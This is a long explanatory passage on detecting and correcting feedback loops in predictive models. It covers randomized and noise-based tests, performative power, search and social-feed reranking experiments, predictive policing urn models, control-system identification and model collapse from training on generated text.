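The researchers' own method, CheckerBoard, makes that distinction by experiment. It divides the range of one feature into bands and predicts 0 and 1 in alternate bands, regardless of the usual model's predictions. After a fixed number of cases, 1,000 by default, it swaps the predictions. If cases become more common in whichever bands are currently given a particular prediction, the prediction is probably the cause, since an unrelated trend is unlikely to reverse every time the predictions do.

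CheckerBoard worked well in many simulations, but it isn't ready for routine use. When there was no loop, it still reported one in up to 20 percent of runs, although the researchers had set the statistical threshold at 1 percent. It failed completely on data adapted from credit-card records, in which only 0.172 percent of cases belonged to the rarer class. The researchers found no real data with a known loop to test it on, so they added artificial loops to existing datasets.

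Its most important failure is that it can't detect a loop that has already settled, because the data have stopped changing and there is no drift left to find. The detection rate fell noticeably even when an ordinary model made only a quarter of the predictions and CheckerBoard made the rest, because the ordinary model had pushed the data close to a stable state. The lender stuck at 20 percent sees the same default rate every month, so an alarm that it installs now will not go off. It would have needed the alarm when it first deployed the model.

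### Adding noise to live predictions

A settled loop can still respond to a deliberate disturbance. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes making very small disturbances all the time. In its main example, a search engine predicts which pages are news and has learned that news pages get many clicks. It displays the pages it rates as news more prominently, so they get more clicks, which raises its next prediction. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's would not expose this feedback, because the two are nearly always similar with or without it.

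The proposed test has three steps:

1. Add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, and keep a record of that number.
2. Wait until the model makes its next prediction about the same page.
3. Check whether pages that happened to get a positive number now have higher predictions than pages that got a negative one.

The random numbers have nothing to do with what is on the page or with any trend in the news. If they are related to the next round of predictions, feedback must be the reason. In the simplest case, raising a prediction by one unit raises the next one by β, and an analyst can estimate β as the slope of a regression line:

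β = covariance of the next prediction with the added noise ÷ variance of the added noise

This β means much the same as in Hardt's example of the video site. But the noise test compares pages within the same period instead of comparing successive retrainings, so a general change in behaviour affects both sides equally.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly s/(σ√n), where n is the number of predictions, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and s is the standard deviation of the part of the next predictions that an analyst could not have guessed from the current ones. If s is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, then 100,000 predictions give a standard error of about 0.016, which is usually enough to detect a β of 0.05. If the operator halves the noise to disturb users less, it needs four times as many predictions for the same precision.

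This method doesn't require the operator to know how the feedback works. Large companies run many models that use one another's outputs, and nobody may understand every route by which a prediction can feed back into the model that made it. Switching one model off to see what happens may also break the systems that depend on it.

Wager and colleagues tried the method on logs from a classifier that a search engine was using at the time. They added artificial feedback to the logs, using about half a dozen rules that raised the values of some of a page's features after a high prediction. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke one of its mathematical assumptions. This was a fairly demanding test, but it used artificial feedback and didn't measure how real users responded to noisy predictions.

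A test with small noise can also miss a forecast's effect on outcomes when operators act on cut-offs. The lender whose forecasts are stuck at 20 percent charges the high interest rate for any forecast above 10 percent. If it shifts each forecast up or down by a point or two, every borrower still pays the high rate and the estimated β is zero. The test would work only if the noise were large enough to take some forecasts below 10 percent, and the lender would then be running a real experiment on its interest rates.

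### Assigning predictions by chance

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026), a follow-up to the work on drift, replaces each prediction with a random 1 or 0. The people or systems that act on predictions respond to it as usual, and the operator records the outcomes. If outcomes differ between the cases given a 1 and those given a 0 by more than chance can explain, the predictions are affecting the outcomes. Operators can run this test before they have trained a model. It raises concerns about cost and ethics when a random prediction could lead a doctor to withhold treatment.

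Comparing the outcomes of cases that a real model labelled 1 with those it labelled 0 isn't enough to show that the model is making itself look right. A good model's two groups will have different outcomes even if nobody sees the predictions, because the model is designed to separate cases by outcome.

The paper gives a formula for the number of cases needed. If a proportion p₀ of the group with prediction 0 has the outcome, and a proportion p₁ of the group with prediction 1, then the number per group is

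N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] ÷ [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

The constant 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level in a standard test, the chi-squared test. For outcome rates of 30 and 35 percent, the first bracket in the formula is 0.8775 and the second is 0.005, so N is about 670 per group.

With 670 cases per group, an experiment has only about an even chance of detecting the effect. That is the group size at which the test result lands exactly on the threshold if the outcome rates equal their averages. Results of real experiments vary around the average, and about half fall short of the threshold. Researchers usually plan for at least an 80 percent chance of detection, which takes about twice as many cases, or nearly 1,400 per group.

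Large effects can be detected with far fewer cases. The lender stuck at a default rate of 20 percent would have a rate of 5 percent at the low interest rate, and the formula gives 37 borrowers per group for that difference. Even if it doubled that number, the lender could probably discover its mistake with about 150 loans in total.

Small effects quickly become impractical to detect. According to the formula, distinguishing 30 percent from 31 percent requires more than 16,000 cases per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of outcome rates that an operator can't reliably tell apart with the number of cases it can collect. With a base rate of 30 percent and 100 cases per group, an operator can't reliably detect an increase smaller than about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 cases per group, the threshold is about 4 points, and with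 10,000, about 1.3. An operator that finds no effect should therefore report which effects its experiment could have found. Gower-Winter and Krempl also suggest that if the likely effects are too subtle to detect and experiments are too costly or unethical, deploying a model may be inappropriate unless some other method can detect them.

They also applied the test to real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop. For part of its traffic, the shop had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. The researchers treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) and no detectable effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). But the effect for men was tiny and clicks were rare, so the test often missed it in smaller samples. It detected the effect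 in 9 percent of random samples of 10,000 and 52 percent of random samples of 100,000. Position on a page is also only a stand-in for a prediction, so these results are more useful for judging how much data the test needs than for learning about self-validating models.

The test has limits that larger samples don't remove. It compares averages, so it misses the effect of predictions that help some people and harm others equally. Suppose a high interest rate made half of a lender's borrowers default 5 percentage points more often, and made the other half more careful, so that they defaulted 5 points less often. The two groups in the experiment would then have the same average default rate. So although a difference shows that predictions affect outcomes, finding none doesn't rule out an effect. Outcomes that take years to appear delay the answer, and errors in recording outcomes can hide a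 real effect or create a false one.

Finally, the test needs outcomes from both groups, so it fails if a random prediction of "high risk" leads a bank to refuse the loan. The bank would have to lend to randomly chosen applicants instead, as Monedo did.

### Measuring a company's influence from outside

Wager and colleagues' noise method and Gower-Winter and Krempl's coin-toss method both require the operator to alter the model's predictions. A company that profits from a feedback loop may prefer not to look for it, so regulators and researchers need ways to measure a model's influence without the company's help.

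Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define the quantity that such an investigator would want to know. Let z(u) be the data about person u under the company's current system, and let z_f(u) be the data there would have been if the company had taken some other action f, such as deploying a different ranking algorithm. The company's performative power is

P = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average over all people u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

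E stands for expected value. P is how far the company could move people on average if it chose the action that moves them most. The investigator decides which people, actions and kinds of data to include. For the lender stuck at 20 percent, switching to the low interest rate would reduce the default rate by 15 points, so P is at least 0.15 if the data are defaults.

An investigator can estimate the effect of an action without knowing how the company's algorithm works or what the company is trying to achieve. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that investigators can use the measure in advance, to assess whether a platform could plausibly cause some change, or in retrospect, to assess how much change a past decision caused.

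Performative power (P) also limits how much a company can gain by steering people instead of predicting them. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a company trains a model on the data it already has, the model's performative risk is at most 4LP higher than that of the performatively optimal model, where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. If P is close to zero, ordinary training is nearly as good as anything else, and a regulator has little to correct.

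Experiments can't easily show that P is small, because P is a maximum over everything the company could do, and measuring the effect of one action gives only a lower bound. For example, Hardt and colleagues reuse an earlier estimate of how an advertisement's position in a search engine affects clicks. A higher position brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing, an increase of 21 percent over the baseline. The search engine's power over those clicks must be at least that large, but some other change might have had a much bigger effect.

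Studying companies one at a time can also mislead. Hardt and colleagues analyse a market in which many firms with the same aims each serve an equal share of the population. As the number of firms grows, each one's power over the whole population shrinks towards zero, and the market approaches a performatively stable model. Together, however, the firms have as much power as a monopoly. An investigator who measured each lender separately might find that none had much influence over default rates, even if their combined use of similar models kept those rates high.

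### Reordering search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied the idea with a browser extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random, and displayed the results. Sometimes it changed nothing. On Google, it could also swap two of the top three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or do both. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited. Over five months, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

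When the first Google result stayed in place, it received 43 percent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24 percent, losing about 44 percent of its traffic. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Clicks fell further when a demotion was combined with other material on the page. On searches that triggered a shopping box, a lower position, advertisements and the box together reduced clicks on the first result by 66 percent compared with a page that had none of these.

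Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tried are close to performatively stable. If a search engine judged its ranking only by whether the top result got the most clicks, its current order would pass the test, but the alternatives would have passed too.

The experiment can separate the effect of position from the quality of the results by putting different results in the same place. Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension moved either one there. So Google's ranking contains information about what people want, although the raw click counts overstate how much.

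The participants were people the researchers knew and trusted, so the exact percentages may differ for other users. But the European Commission, which fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, independently reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a demotion of two places. The Commission's investigation also included an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because the changes made the results too poor for users, which shows why such experiments need to keep their changes small. Powermeter made smaller changes, and people who tried it in an initial test gave no sign of noticing them.

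### Reordering a social media feed

Clicks are quick to measure, but some of the most serious worries about recommender systems are about people's attitudes. If hostile political posts make users more hostile, and hostile users then engage with more such posts, a feed that predicts engagement could create the audience for these posts by showing them.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested the first part of this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, such as support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these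 signs. The server then reordered the feed, which delayed it by about three seconds when a participant first opened it.

The study ran for ten days with 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, and the extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the two parallel experiments in detail. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of randomly chosen participants and left them in place for the rest. In the other, it added extra hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds, to the feeds of randomly chosen participants. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

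| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth the day after the study | 95% confidence interval | Effect measured within the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 | +3.24 degrees |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 | −2.56 degrees |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The estimates seem large for a week of reordering, but both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. It's reassuring that the two experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions. Seventy-four percent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

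The researchers don't know how long the effects last. They recruited only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political posts, during an unusually tense election season. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which changed how much people saw from like-minded sources or showed posts chronologically, found no effect on polarisation. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a comment by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn against assuming that findings from one platform, or from Twitter four years earlier, apply to X today.

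The evidence for the rest of the loop is weaker. X's algorithm would reinforce itself in this way only if users who had become more hostile engaged more with hostile posts, leading the algorithm to show them even more. Piccardi and colleagues found that neither change significantly affected how often people reposted or liked what they saw, or how long they spent on X. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The study is therefore good evidence that the order of a feed can change attitudes, but it provides little evidence that those attitudes then affect the ranking. Testing that would require a longer experiment that also tracked which posts X's own algorithm selected for each participant.

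Researchers can use a browser extension to rearrange a volunteer's search results or social feed because these pass through the volunteer's computer. They can't use one to approve a refused loan or restore a patient's radiotherapy. To check a model in those settings, outsiders need the cooperation of the organisation using it, comparable records from elsewhere, or the legal power to demand an experiment.

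## How much outside evidence does a correction need?

Police departments that practise predictive policing use records of past crimes to forecast where crime will happen, and they send patrols there. Those patrols find some of the crimes in the next round of records. Residents report the rest, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Because the records contain both kinds, policing is a useful case for working out how much outside evidence it takes to correct a feedback loop.

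### Two areas and one officer

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the problem to an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A, and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. One officer patrols one area a day:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, λA or λB.
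3. Put the ball back. If the officer found a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues define success as giving each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols. But the urn settles on an arbitrary lasting split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If it starts with more balls, it stays near its initial proportions. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A would get about 62 percent of patrols indefinitely, give or take 3 points.

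The result is more extreme when the crime rates differ. If A has a rate of 10 percent and B a rate of 11 percent, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, because each black ball leads to new black balls slightly faster than each red ball leads to new red ones, and nothing stops the gap from growing.

This result describes the infinitely long run, and convergence can be very slow. On average, when B's records multiply by some factor, A's multiply by that factor raised to the power λA/λB, which here is 10/11. Starting from equal records, B's would have to multiply by about 177,000 before A's share of patrols fell to a quarter. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, an increase of about fivefold is enough. Discarding old records also speeds up the shift, because the neglected area's records expire and no patrols go there to replace them. PredPol, for years the most widely used commercial system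 in the United States, trained on a limited window of recent records.

### Adding reports from residents

Now suppose that residents of both areas report crimes every day, at the true rates, wherever the officer happens to be. Their reports get a weight of w, and the officer's discoveries get a weight of 1 − w. The urn settles when the share of red among the new balls equals the share of red already there. If B has more crime, A's share of patrols, x, is then

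x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

κ = w(λA + λB) ÷ [(1 − w)(λB − λA)]

Here λ* is A's true share of crime, and κ compares the strength of the reports with the loop's pull towards B.

With rates of 10 and 30 percent, λ* is 25 percent. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, κ is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so x = 1.5 − √(2.25 − 0.5), or about 18 percent. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on reports (w) | Residents' share of all the evidence | A's share of patrols (should be 25%) |
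|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 24% |
| 1 | 100% | 25% |

Any weight on reports keeps A's share of patrols from falling to zero, but A gets its full share only if the model excludes what the officer finds. The loop is also easier to limit when the areas have similar rates. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, a weight of 0.1 on reports gives A 38 percent of patrols instead of the 48 percent it should get.

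So the size of the problem depends on who supplies the records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives a rough breakdown for crime in general: victims and witnesses report about 80 percent of recorded crimes, and police at the scene report about 6 percent. If we count only those two groups, residents supply 93 percent of the evidence. With that mix, A loses only one percentage point in the table. Drug possession is different because few people phone the police about it and officers find most of it by looking.

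### Correcting for where police looked

Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no reports. It keeps each record with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone to the other area. Suppose that both areas have a crime rate of 10 percent, but police go to A on 90 percent of days and to B on the rest. Over 1,000 days they find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The repair keeps each record from A with 10 percent probability and each record from B with 90 percent probability, which leaves about 9 from each.

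Throwing away 82 of 100 records wastes data. The department can instead keep them all and divide each area's count by the chance of a patrol there, so that 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both give 100. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, since 1952. If the data also include residents' reports, the correction applies only to crimes officers found, so the department has to record who discovered each crime.

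The researchers tested the repair with data from the best-known simulation in this field, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016). Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011, and compared those records with estimates of where drug users lived, based partly on a national health survey. HRDAG, a human-rights statistics group, reports in its summary *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* that drug crime was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods in the police records but spread across the city in the health estimates. The algorithm would have sent police back to the places they already over-policed.

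Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replies in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the main point doesn't depend on those estimates. Even if a department started with representative records, patrols that found extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them would soon make the records unrepresentative.

Ensign and colleagues used the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents and a quieter one chosen at random. Based on estimated drug use, the busiest area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols when paired with the second-busiest and 61.0 percent when paired with the quieter one. When the urn was updated only with officers' discoveries, it moved towards sending every patrol to the busiest area. Adding equally weighted reports brought it closer to the right shares, but it still missed them (the formula above gives about 60 and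 66 percent). With the repair, it appeared to converge on the right shares.

They then put the same filter in front of PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The patrol shares varied wildly between runs without the filter. Adding it made them fluctuate around the right values, though still with a lot of noise.

### What a correction depends on

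The repair divides by the chance of a patrol, so that chance can't be zero. If it is tiny, the operator has to wait a long time for enough data. Estimating a crime rate of 10 percent with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 visits. A department that sends out 100 patrols a day would need 900 days if one percent of them went to the neglected area, or 90 days if 10 percent did. The repair can't work for the bank that never lends to a certain kind of applicant, because the chance of a loan is zero.

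The operator must also know the actual chance that police visited each area. Suppose the department believes police went to A on 90 percent of days and B on the other 10 percent, but officers sometimes went to B instead of A, so the real figures were 80 and 20. If each area has a crime on 10 percent of days, police find 80 crimes in A and 20 in B over 1,000 days. Dividing by the mistaken chances of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 89 and 200, so B seems to have more than twice as much crime as A. An error of the same size distorts the estimate more in areas police rarely visit.

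If the operator relies on reports instead, the reports must not depend on the model. If the aim is to restore what would have happened without the loop, as well as to fix the forecasts, the loop's effects on the world must be reversible.

Control engineers met much the same problem when they tried to learn how a machine works while a controller was running it. Take an invented heating system in which

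next deviation from the target temperature = a × current deviation + b × heating

and a thermostat sets the heating to −0.8 times the current deviation. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, each deviation is half the one before. But the deviations would also halve if a were 0.5 and b were zero, which would mean that the heater was broken and the room was returning to the target temperature by itself. As long as the thermostat follows its rule exactly, no amount of temperature data can distinguish these cases.

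*Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a paper on electrical loads, states the general result that identification isn't feasible under constant feedback with no outside disturbance. With a disturbance, the remaining bias tends to be small if the disturbance is large compared with the system's own noise. In the heating example, an engineer could add small random changes to the heating and see how the temperature responds, just as noise can be added to a search engine's predictions to detect feedback.

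The added signal also has to be varied enough. Engineers call a signal "persistently exciting" of order n if no fixed linear relationship holds among its last n values. Turning the heating up by a constant amount gives only order 1, whereas independent coin tosses satisfy the condition for every n. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that a probing signal above a certain order makes the data informative enough to identify the system, and designs such signals within limits on how far they disturb the output. Those limits matter because a controller tries to keep the system steady, while learning requires it to move. *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control* (2020) describes these two aims as antagonistic.

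Changing the rule can also work. If the thermostat's multiplier drops from 0.8 to 0.4, each deviation becomes 0.7 times the last instead of 0.5 times. The two results imply that a is 0.9 and b is 0.5. Operators change their rules fairly often for ordinary business reasons, and a researcher who knows exactly when and how the rules changed can sometimes learn from those changes.

### Crime reports are skewed too

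The model doesn't select which residents report crimes, but their reports still aren't a random sample of crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates a model that learns only from victims' reports. The simulation is based on a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá. The share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 percent in one district to 33 percent in others. If two districts with those reporting rates had equal crime, a model that relied entirely on reports would give the first one 28 percent of patrols. That share wouldn't fall to zero, but it wouldn't move closer to half over time.

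Each day in the simulation, the model picked the 50 square kilometres of the city with the most predicted crime. Usaquén, the district with the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, got 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, got 126.1 percent. A place in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

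Akpinar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, dividing each district's predictions by its exact reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but the hot spots were often on the wrong streets, because one multiplier for a whole district can't show where within it the unreported crimes happened. Fixing that would take separate representative surveys in hundreds of small areas. The American victimisation survey covers around 95,000 households but publishes only national figures and averages for urban, suburban and rural areas, so it can't correct a map of any one city.

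Guessing the direction of the skew is also risky. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which assaults between Black people had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, at 44 percent, although one might expect reporting rates to be lowest in mainly Black American neighbourhoods.

A cheaper approach compares each area's records with those of similar areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) does this using only crime records. It can flag a district whose reporting looks odd, which helps in deciding where to run a survey. But the comparison adds no outside evidence, and the paper warns that finding a divergence is not the same as estimating the missing crime. If a whole group of similar districts under-reports, none of them will stand out.

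Reports may also depend on policing, and so indirectly on the model. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites longitudinal research that links people's willingness to report crime with their earlier experiences as victims and their contact with police. In *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, reporting rises with trust in institutions, so a reform can increase recorded crime even if actual crime doesn't change. If heavy patrols make residents trust the police more, the extra reports will confirm the forecast, but crime will seem to fall if patrols alienate them. Measuring serious offences can reduce this problem. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, used them partly because reports of them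 are less likely to depend on whether police are around.

### Effects that outlast the model

In the urn model, crime rates never change, so the repair works whenever it is made. Real feedback loops can change the people in them. Suppose the lender stuck at a 20 percent default rate lowers its interest rate. Borrowers who defaulted at the high interest rate now have damaged credit records and no savings, so perhaps 12 percent of the group (an invented figure) default at the low one, when only 5 percent would have done so originally. A trial of the low interest rate will measure the 12 percent correctly, and the lender should use that figure for its next loans. But the lender can't learn from the trial that the figure would originally have been 5 percent. It would need old records or a comparable group of people who never faced the high interest rate. The basic theory of performative prediction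 leaves out such after-effects.

Policing offers some likely examples, though nobody seems to have measured the lasting effect. In Florida, the Pasco County Sheriff's Office used an algorithm to list likely offenders, including minors, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, former deputies said the instruction was to keep up the pressure until people moved away or sued. The office ended the programme permanently in a 2024 settlement, but that doesn't reverse any moves the programme caused. Chicago kept a list that scored residents on their risk of being involved in a shooting. People on it were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. The city dropped the list in 2019, but any arrests it caused may still be in police records, where a later model could learn from them.

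The institutions may not change back either. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year. But R Street Institute reports that another company, SoundThinking, took over the clients of PredPol's successor and now includes prediction in a wider set of products. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review, argues that once such technology is common, it's very hard to take away the powers it gives the police.

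### What happened in real cities

Nobody can determine how strong these loops are from simulation alone. The news site The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac's study didn't use any predictions that police had actually received, and vendors hadn't published their raw data. PredPol says it never used drug offences or arrests to make predictions.

In the urn model, patrols find crime without preventing any, but departments send out patrols mainly to deter it. *Hot Spots Policing and Crime Reduction*, another systematic review, concludes that concentrating police in high-crime spots reduces crime and doesn't seem to push it into the surrounding streets. If a predictive model learns from residents' reports, deterrence works against the loop, because burglaries fall, fewer reports come in, and the model sends the patrols somewhere else. Deterrence also makes the reports harder to interpret,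 since an area may look safe only because police are there. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates Baltimore, omits deterrence and lists this as a limitation.

The most relevant experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. Chance decided whether PredPol's type of algorithm or a human analyst had drawn the map, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests:

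| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts' boxes | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The North Hollywood figures for the algorithm are adjusted because it ran on fewer days. Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm selected busier places. Total arrests in each division hardly changed, and the racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly.

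This is reassuring about using the algorithm in place of an analyst's map for one day, but it is much weaker evidence about a feedback loop. Officers switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so both drew on the same accumulating records, and any distortion would have affected both. The algorithm also didn't use arrests as an input. If it had, a doubling of arrests in the chosen boxes could have fed a loop. The numbers were small too. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 percent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76 percent in the algorithm's, a gap that could easily be chance but could also be real. Brantingham and colleagues point out that their study can't show whether arrests were already biased under both methods, and they are pessimistic about models that use arrests or discretionary offences. Akpinar and colleagues describe Brantingham's team as affiliated with PredPol.

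Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied real PredPol boxes without running an experiment. In November 2019, a large American police agency added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes its system used, which changed the boxes that officers saw. PredPol kept computing boxes the old way in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that nobody received after it.

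Sending police to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Racial disparities in arrests also grew for both traffic incidents and serious violence, though the change for violence came mostly from fewer arrests of white people. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime in the data. A model trained on burglary reports would tend to move police away from places they had just patrolled, while one trained on traffic offences would tend to send them back.

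There is little other field evidence. The 2024 systematic review of predictive policing found 161 studies, of which only 6 tested predictions in the field. The other 155 analysed past data, mostly to see how accurately an algorithm could predict recorded crime, and a model caught in a feedback loop could do well on that test. Even good experiments often have few crimes to count. In Philadelphia, patrols in marked cars reduced property crime by 31 percent, but the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) records that this was a reduction of three crimes over three months in three patrolled areas.

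Some results suggest that loops are weak in ordinary use. Akpinar and colleagues note that officers in the Pittsburgh experiment made only 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols, which would hardly affect anyone's records. R Street Institute mentions an analysis which found that almost none of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. If the model had been making itself look right, more of them would have matched. Still, none of these field studies compared areas where a model learned from its own patrols' discoveries with areas where it didn't, over a long enough period for a loop to develop. The runaway loop has been proved in the urn model and reproduced in simulations, and some of its parts have been measured in real cities, but the whole loop has not been observed there.

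### Language models trained on generated text

Developers now train language models partly on text written by earlier models. If each generation learns mostly from the previous one, errors accumulate and rare words and ideas disappear, a process called model collapse. The outside evidence in this case is text written by people.

With no human text after the first generation, the outcome is bleak. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a lower limit on the expected error for a simple statistical model, a Gaussian, that trains only on its predecessor's output. After G generations, the expected gap between the model's distribution and the original is at least

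1 − exp(−G²d ÷ 128πn)

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample size. A gap of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. If d/n is 0.1, the gap is at least 2 percent after 10 generations and 92 percent after 100. The paper adds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the picture qualitatively.

How much human text is enough depends partly on how faithfully the model reproduces what it learned. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study a process in which every round adds μ units of human text for each unit of generated text. Suppose, to take a toy case, that a sentence can end in two ways and people choose the first 60 percent of the time. Leaving aside random errors, the model's probability p for that ending settles where

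p = [τ(p) + 0.6μ] ÷ (1 + μ)

Here τ(p) is how often the model writes the first ending. Developers often set a model's "temperature" below 1, which makes it favour likely wordings. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that has learned a 60 percent probability for the first ending will write it 69 percent of the time.

| Human text per unit of generated text (μ) | Model's final probability for the first ending (should be 60%) |
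|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 63% |

Much as residents' reports do in the urn, human text pulls the model only part of the way back towards the truth. But at a temperature of exactly 1, τ(p) equals p, and any steady supply of human text, however small, eventually brings the model to 60 percent. This is one reason researchers can disagree about whether a little human text is enough.

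Marchi and colleagues prove that the process will settle near a fixed point if μ is large enough, and their condition requires more human text than an earlier analysis implied. When the random errors are small, the condition requires μ to be roughly 2/(temperature × δ²), where δ is how often people produce the rarest outcome. In the toy case, that is about 25 units of human text per unit of generated text, though 4 units already bring the model within three points of the truth. If the rarest outcome occurs once in a thousand and the temperature is 1, the requirement rises to two million units. No developer could meet that, but the condition is only sufficient, and the real minimum may be far lower. It does suggest that rare kinds of text are the hardest to protect, just as rarely patrolled areas are in policing.

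Keeping old human text is an easier safeguard. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a 2024 result that the drift stays within a fixed limit if developers add generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Experiments with several kinds of model showed the same. The paper also reports a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1 percent generated data can stop a model from improving. These findings are compatible, because a model's errors can stay bounded without shrinking as it gets more data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers define collapse differently. It counts a model as collapsed if the model does significantly worse than it would have after training on the same amount of natural data.

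In practice, developers neither replace all their human text nor keep its share constant. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a more realistic mixture, in which each stage adds the same amount of new human text and the latest model rewrites everything from the stage before. Over six stages, the human share falls from 100 percent to 50, 33, 25, 20 and about 15, so the same amount of new human text has less influence each time.

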